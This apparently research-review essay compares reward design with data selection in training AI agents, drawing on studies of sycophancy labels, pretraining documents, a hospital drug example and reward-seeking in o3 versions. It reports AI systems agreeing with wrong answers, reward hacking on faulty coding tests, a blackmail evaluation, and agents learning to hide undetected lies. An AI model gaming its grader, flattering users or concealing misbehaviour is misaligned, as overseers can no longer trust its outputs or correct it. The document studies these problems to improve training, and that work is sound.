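In one experiment, a user proposes the answer to an addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B has to say whether it is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model earns 1 point for saying so and $s$ points for agreeing, where $s$ is the evaluator's suggestibility. The label gives the model the value of $s$, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and is 0 in the test.

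If the values of $s$ are spread evenly over this range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it. A model without labels therefore has no incentive to become more honest. With labels, it can earn more by being honest when $s$ is below 1 and agreeing when $s$ is above 1. The model wrongly agreed on 47.9% of problems after training without labels and on 21.6% after training with them. Shuffled labels did not help. The method failed in three of the nine runs, and its task was fairly easy because about half of the training cases already rewarded honesty.

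In the other experiment, the feedback was always biased. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on political texts with a progressive or conservative slant, then used the label "UNBIASED". An automated judge rated the model even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels recovered a little under half of the drop caused by the biased texts.

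### Choosing documents for pretraining

All of these methods require the designer to control the training that might do harm. Pretraining on chosen documents might protect a model even from later training that the designer does not control. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made models less misaligned, and that the effect weakened during later training but did not disappear.

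Jose and Stastny ran a harder test, in which the later training rewarded misbehaviour, to see whether documents could replace an inoculation prompt. They generated about 56,000 documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find and fix flaws. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on these documents, mixed with ordinary text, before reinforcement learning on faulty coding tests.

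The documents appeared to work, as the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. The documents had already raised scores on the blackmail test before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out. Inoculation prompts still reduced misalignment in these models, although one prompt did so unreliably.

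Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. Ordinary pretraining presumably links reward hacking with bad intentions, and the new documents may even have strengthened that link. To test whether documents could affect later learning, they wrote about 19,000 different ones saying that reward hackers prefer consequentialist answers to moral questions, meaning answers based on the results of an action. The original model did not associate reward hacking with such answers. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model gave significantly more consequentialist answers, although neither kind of training had much effect on its own.

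These results come from one model and one set of coding tasks, and 200 million tokens is little compared with the trillions that may be used in pretraining. Larger or more specific collections of documents might work better. However, Jose and Stastny cite Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026), who similarly found that the benefits of training on alignment documents often did not last through further post-training. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor way to check whether the documents will protect it.

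### Reward-seeking

A model that trains on many rewards may learn *reward-seeking*, a general tendency to do whatever it expects its grader to score highly, rather than only how to exploit each reward. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

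*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. As a simplified illustration, suppose a designer has 1,000 training steps. In a single environment, all of them can reinforce a trick that works only there. If the designer divides them equally among 100 environments, only 10 steps can reinforce each such trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards.

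This complicates the case for varied data. In CoinRun, moving the coin helped because the correct reward then favoured the intended goal. Variety cannot separate reward-seeking from good behaviour in the same way, because reward-seeking gets just as much reward when the reward is correct and more when it is wrong. Adding environments with faulty rewards may therefore remove many narrow bad habits while strengthening a general habit of reward-seeking. Designers can instead leave out environments that a model can exploit. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models trained on a version of the coding tasks without the loopholes were less misaligned than those that learned to cheat.

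Using prompts and labels that describe the grader also risks teaching the model to adapt to whoever is judging it. When Harris and colleagues varied the label after training, their model agreed with wrong answers more often as the label described a more suggestible evaluator. Such a model may behave well under a strict label only as long as it treats the label as accurate.

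## Whether choosing the data is a way of specifying a reward

Most successes so far depended on someone already knowing what good behaviour looked like. Li and colleagues deleted the hopper's falls from the data and marked the robot arm's successes as the ends of episodes. Designers who use inoculation prompts have to name the behaviour they want to prevent. A sceptic could object that these people did specify a reward, but through the data or the prompt instead of the reward function.

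### The relocation argument

The sceptic's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reliably good behaviour requires something that separates good behaviour from bad.
2. If the training reward does not separate them, the choice of data must.
3. The designer has therefore moved the specification into the data, and has not avoided it.

The first premise is easy to defend. Suppose two designers use the log that contains "steady" and "idle", with the same algorithm and the same training reward. One wants an agent that always chooses steady and the other wants one that always idles, but both get the same agent. Each of its steps can satisfy only one of them, so their true returns add up to at most 10, and at least one designer loses 5 points or more. The training can suit both designers only if some part of it depends on what each of them wants.

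The second premise is too narrow, because the learning algorithm and the environment can also help. In the grid world, a pessimistic learner reached the key, while a clone trained on the same data walked into the lava. As an example of help from the environment, a commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives driving, which people learn quickly partly because engineers and lawmakers have kept redesigning cars, roads and licensing rules to suit human drivers.

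Training data may also be shaped without anyone deliberately choosing it. An engineer who resets a stuck robot may only want to save time. A hospital that lets only qualified staff treat patients is protecting the patients, and may have no plans to train an agent on its records. Li and colleagues point to practices like these as sources of positive data bias.

Sometimes the data is shaped without a person's involvement. Suppose a drone carries its own recorder, and a crash destroys the recorder before it can save the last few seconds. Each crash then cuts a recording short, just as an operator would. A pessimistic learner could learn from these recordings to stay in the air, even though nobody judged the flights.

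The sceptic can reply that the recordings help only a designer who wants the drone to stay in the air. If the drone is supposed to finish by diving into a net, and the dive destroys the recorder, the same process removes the ending the designer wants. Anyone relying on the process therefore has to know beforehand that it favours good behaviour. They also need to know that the data contain some good behaviour, because deleting bad episodes helps only if good ones remain.

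This reply seems right. A habit can produce helpful data without anyone intending it, but it can just as easily produce harmful data, as when the clinic's doctors rarely referred one group of patients. So a designer has no reason to expect an unintended habit to lead to good behaviour without knowing something about the habit or testing the result.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "specification" means. If it means any information about what the designer wants, the conclusion is true, but it applies to every method. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, defines the problem as finding

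$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\; S\big(L(E,R),\,I\big)$$

where $L(E,R)$ is the policy that an algorithm learns in environment $E$ from reward $R$, $I$ is the designer's instruction, and $S$ scores how well the policy's behaviour fits the instruction. The designer no longer writes the reward but still has to supply the instruction and a way to score the behaviour.

Choosing the data does not specify a reward if "specification" means a score for every outcome, written in advance. An engineer who resets a robot never writes those scores and only has to judge the situations that come up. Moving the specification into the choice of data can therefore reduce the work, but it may also make the specification harder to inspect.

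### Whether a reward can describe good behaviour

People who say an agent needs a reward may mean that a reward can describe good behaviour, that somebody has to write one, or that training has to use one. These claims need different evidence.

The claim about description is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed. It holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

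- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** a preference between A and B stays the same if we mix each, in the same proportion, with the same third option.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
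- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

The value of a history $h$ with a step $t$ added at the front is then

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

which is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Real goals can break these conditions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness because values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable. Limits on risk can break independence. Suppose a designer wants the highest cure rate with at most a 10% chance of serious harm. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and harms 10%, while treatment B cures 80% and harms 20%, so only A is allowed. Now suppose half the patients, chosen at random, get a harmless treatment that cures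 40%. If the others get A, 50% of all patients are cured and 5% are harmed. If they get B, 60% are cured and 10% are harmed, which is within the limit, so the designer now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals do not always fit the reward hypothesis.

A pessimistic learner must never leave the data, so the constrained problem it solves sets the limit on departures at zero. If avoiding even the smallest chance of leaving matters more than any amount of reward, the preference violates continuity. The rarer the departures, the larger the penalty must be, so no finite penalty can reproduce this preference in every environment. In a single environment with finitely many states and actions, however, a large enough penalty works if some policy stays within the data.

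The sceptic can therefore redescribe a dataset as a reward, at least in one environment. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives the simplest way to do this. If we already know which deterministic policy we want, we can give the agent +1 when its action matches the policy and −1 otherwise. For a dataset, we can give 0 for state-action pairs in the support and −1 for all others, so that the best policies are exactly those that stay within the support. But this doesn't save the designer any work, because they must know the policy or the support before they can write the reward.

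Some tasks can't be specified by either a reward or a dataset. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent can go left or right in each of two states, and must choose each action in exactly one state. It can go left in the first state and right in the second, or the other way round. Any reward that makes both plans optimal makes going left optimal in both states, so an agent that always goes left is optimal too. Similarly, a dataset that records both plans contains both actions in both states, so a learner can always go left without leaving the data's support. Including the agent's earlier choice in the state solves both problems.

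### Whether somebody has to write a reward

Abel and colleagues distinguish between deciding what the task is and expressing it to the agent. In their thought experiment, Alice has a task in mind and Bob is the agent who must learn it. Alice can define the task as a set of acceptable policies, without writing a reward herself. An algorithm then looks for a reward that makes those policies optimal and every other policy worse, and reports if there is none.

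This requires Alice to know Bob's environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. Data selection has a similar weakness, since the deletions that helped the thermostat in one house made it worse in the draughtier one.

Agents trained on zero rewards show more directly that an informative reward is not always necessary. The case for writing one is stronger when an agent produces its own data. Byrnes argues that the reward is a tiny part of such an agent's code but has a massive influence on its behaviour. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by trial and error, received +1 for winning and −1 for losing. With the signs reversed, Byrnes says, it would become extremely good at losing. Unlike the hopper agents, it would play new games under the reversed reward, so no fixed dataset would limit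 what it learned.

Byrnes expects future agents with general intelligence to learn largely in this way, and warns that the wrong reward could make them indifferent to whether people live or die. If so, choosing a dataset at the start will give limited protection, because the agent will go on to collect its own data. A good reward would therefore be valuable, but Byrnes calls the right reward an open question and says there may not be one.

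### Whether training has to use a reward

Behaviour cloning uses no reward, and a pessimistic learner trained with every reward set to zero gets no information about the task from its reward. So training does not always need a reward to produce good behaviour, though it may need one to do much better than the recorded behaviour.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximise reward. In their example, an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and build a corporation. They conclude that many different rewards could lead to general intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes their reliance on a single number as the reward.

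Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about ability. Even if it is right, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become very able and still treat people badly. If almost any reward can make an agent capable, we can infer little from its capability about whether the reward was good. Silver and colleagues also doubt that offline data can be enough for intelligence, because records of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine.

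Alex Turner agrees that rewards shape agents but denies that they should be read as goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner considers a person who presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up, but does not automatically make the agent want the button pressed. Turner thinks the important question is which patterns of thought the training strengthens, and that a designer need not find a reward that would be safe to maximise.

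On this view, the data and the reward specify behaviour together. Turner notes that if the goal is the only red object in training, rewarding the agent for reaching the goal equally rewards it for reaching red objects. The CoinRun agents, for example, received the right reward but learned to run to the end of the level.

Turner limits the argument to methods that directly adjust the probabilities of actions, including those used on many language models. It does not apply to pessimistic value iteration, which calculates the value of each action and chooses the highest. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer Gwern that a broad range of algorithms do treat reward as the target. Højmark and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's o3 are also some evidence against Turner's expectation, since later versions more often did what their grader favoured. The relocation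 argument holds whether or not the agent makes button presses its goal, because somebody still has to decide when to press the button.

A perfect specification might make reinforcement learning unnecessary. In a comment under *Reward Function Design*, a companion to Byrnes's essay, the writer asks why anyone who could write the desired motivation perfectly in code would use it as a reward. They could put it directly into the part of the agent that plans and avoid the risk that training produces a different motivation.

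### Scoring outcomes or excluding actions

A designer who writes a reward has to put different things on one scale. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A rule that excludes actions needs only a yes or no for each action, so it avoids some of these comparisons, but not all, because the agent still has to choose among the actions that remain.

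Exact rewards can be hard to learn from, so experts typically replace them with rewards that give more frequent feedback and adjust these by trial and error, as *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes. The resulting rewards are often poor. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to the rewards in published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

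Better methods can reduce the work of specifying a reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) presents a method that starts from a description of the task, helps the designer list measurable outcomes and selects a small set of terms that covers them. The designer then compares examples, and each answer narrows the range of possible weights. The designer no longer has to choose the weights directly but still has to say which outcome is better.

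How many actions the designer must exclude depends on how wrong the reward might be. Suppose each state offers ten actions, one of which is best. If the training reward wrongly ranks only one other action above the best one, removing that other action is enough. If the training reward could be anything, the designer generally has to remove all nine others, which amounts to writing out the best policy. Stopping bad episodes is often easier, because the operator only has to recognise when an episode has gone wrong and doesn't need to know the best action.

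Bratman and colleagues distinguish whether a good training reward exists from whether it is worth the effort of finding. The same distinction applies to data. If there is a best policy, a record of its behaviour is a dataset that makes the training reward irrelevant, but this is little help to a designer who has no one to demonstrate that policy.

Neither approach can deal with bad behaviour that nobody detects. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying punishes only the lies that someone notices. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that almost all rewards in the literature depend on visible behaviour in this way and would eventually teach a powerful agent to hide its misbehaviour. A filter that deletes every detected lie has a similar flaw, because it leaves only successful lies in the data. If the training reward favours lying, a pessimistic learner can still learn to lie from those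 examples.

A designer can also combine the two approaches by writing a reward and limiting how far the agent relies on it. Inverse reward design, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops further, treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, so the agent can work out when to trust it. Pessimism has a similar effect, because the reward then only needs to be accurate for recorded behaviour. This is easier to check than accuracy for everything an agent might try.

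### A hospital that records only what its doctors allowed

Suppose a hospital wants to train an agent to choose between two drugs for an infection. A senior doctor reviews every prescription and refuses any that look dangerous, and the hospital keeps no record of the refused ones. One patient in five has kidney disease. For these patients the newer drug is more likely to cure the infection, but it causes kidney failure in a fifth of cases, so the doctor never allows it.

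| Patients | Drug | Share of prescriptions | Recover from infection | Kidney failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | Older | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| Healthy kidneys | Newer | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Kidney disease | Older | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Kidney disease | Newer | 0% | 75% | 20% |

The training reward is 1 if the patient recovers from the infection and 0 otherwise. An agent that could try every treatment would learn to give everyone the newer drug. To prevent this by correcting the reward, somebody has to think of kidney failure, make sure the hospital measures it and decide how bad it is compared with an infection that persists. If a kidney failure costs $w$ points, the older drug is better for patients with kidney disease when

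$$0.60 > 0.75 - 0.20\,w$$

so $w$ must be above 0.75. Most people would probably agree that it is. If the newer drug caused kidney failure in only 2% of these patients, $w$ would have to be above 7.5, and reasonable doctors might disagree.

A pessimistic learner with enough of the hospital's records does not need such a number. Although its reward ignores kidney failure, it gives patients with kidney disease the older drug, because the records contain no other treatment for them. It gives everyone else the newer drug, and 80% of them recover, compared with 74% when the doctors chose the drug.

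The doctors' refusals supply only part of the specification, because they do not show which drug is better for patients with healthy kidneys. If the hospital instead rewards short stays, and these patients go home sooner on the older drug, the agent always prescribes the older drug. Only 70% of these patients then recover, a lower rate than when the doctors prescribed.

Mistakes in the choice of data can also be harder to notice than mistakes in the reward. If the reward leaves out kidney failure and the agent is free to prescribe anything, patients will suffer kidney failure and somebody may notice, though only after the harm is done. Suppose instead that the makers of the newer drug have removed the danger to the kidneys, but the doctor still refuses out of habit to prescribe it to patients with kidney disease. The records look the same as before, so they don't show that 15 more of every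 100 such patients would recover on the newer drug.

The most dangerous case is when the doctor knows something that the records leave out. Suppose the records do not show who has kidney disease, and the doctor avoided giving those patients the newer drug. The drug then appears to cure 80% of patients, compared with 67% for the older one, and to cause no kidney failure. The agent gives it to everyone, and 4% of all patients suffer kidney failure. A reward with the right penalty for kidney failure would not help, because the records contain no case of it.

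Robotics has a related problem. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three leading reward models for robots gave high scores to unsafe or careless behaviour that people would penalise. They attribute this to a shortage of failures in the training data. Failures are costly to collect, and researchers often filter them out or do not release them. Including even a modest amount of real bad behaviour in the data brought the models' scores closer to people's judgements.

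The hospital can get some of this information without harming anyone, by recording each refused prescription and the reason for it. The agent's designers would then learn that kidney disease matters and could add it to the records. They could also check whether an old refusal still makes sense. But once they turn the refusals into penalties, they are writing part of a reward.

The agent still can't do better than the best combination of recorded treatments. The hospital needs a trial to find out whether a low dose of the newer drug is safe for patients with kidney disease. Someone has to rule out doses that are too dangerous to try before the trial starts, and once it ends someone has to decide how much risk of kidney failure to accept for a better chance of recovery.
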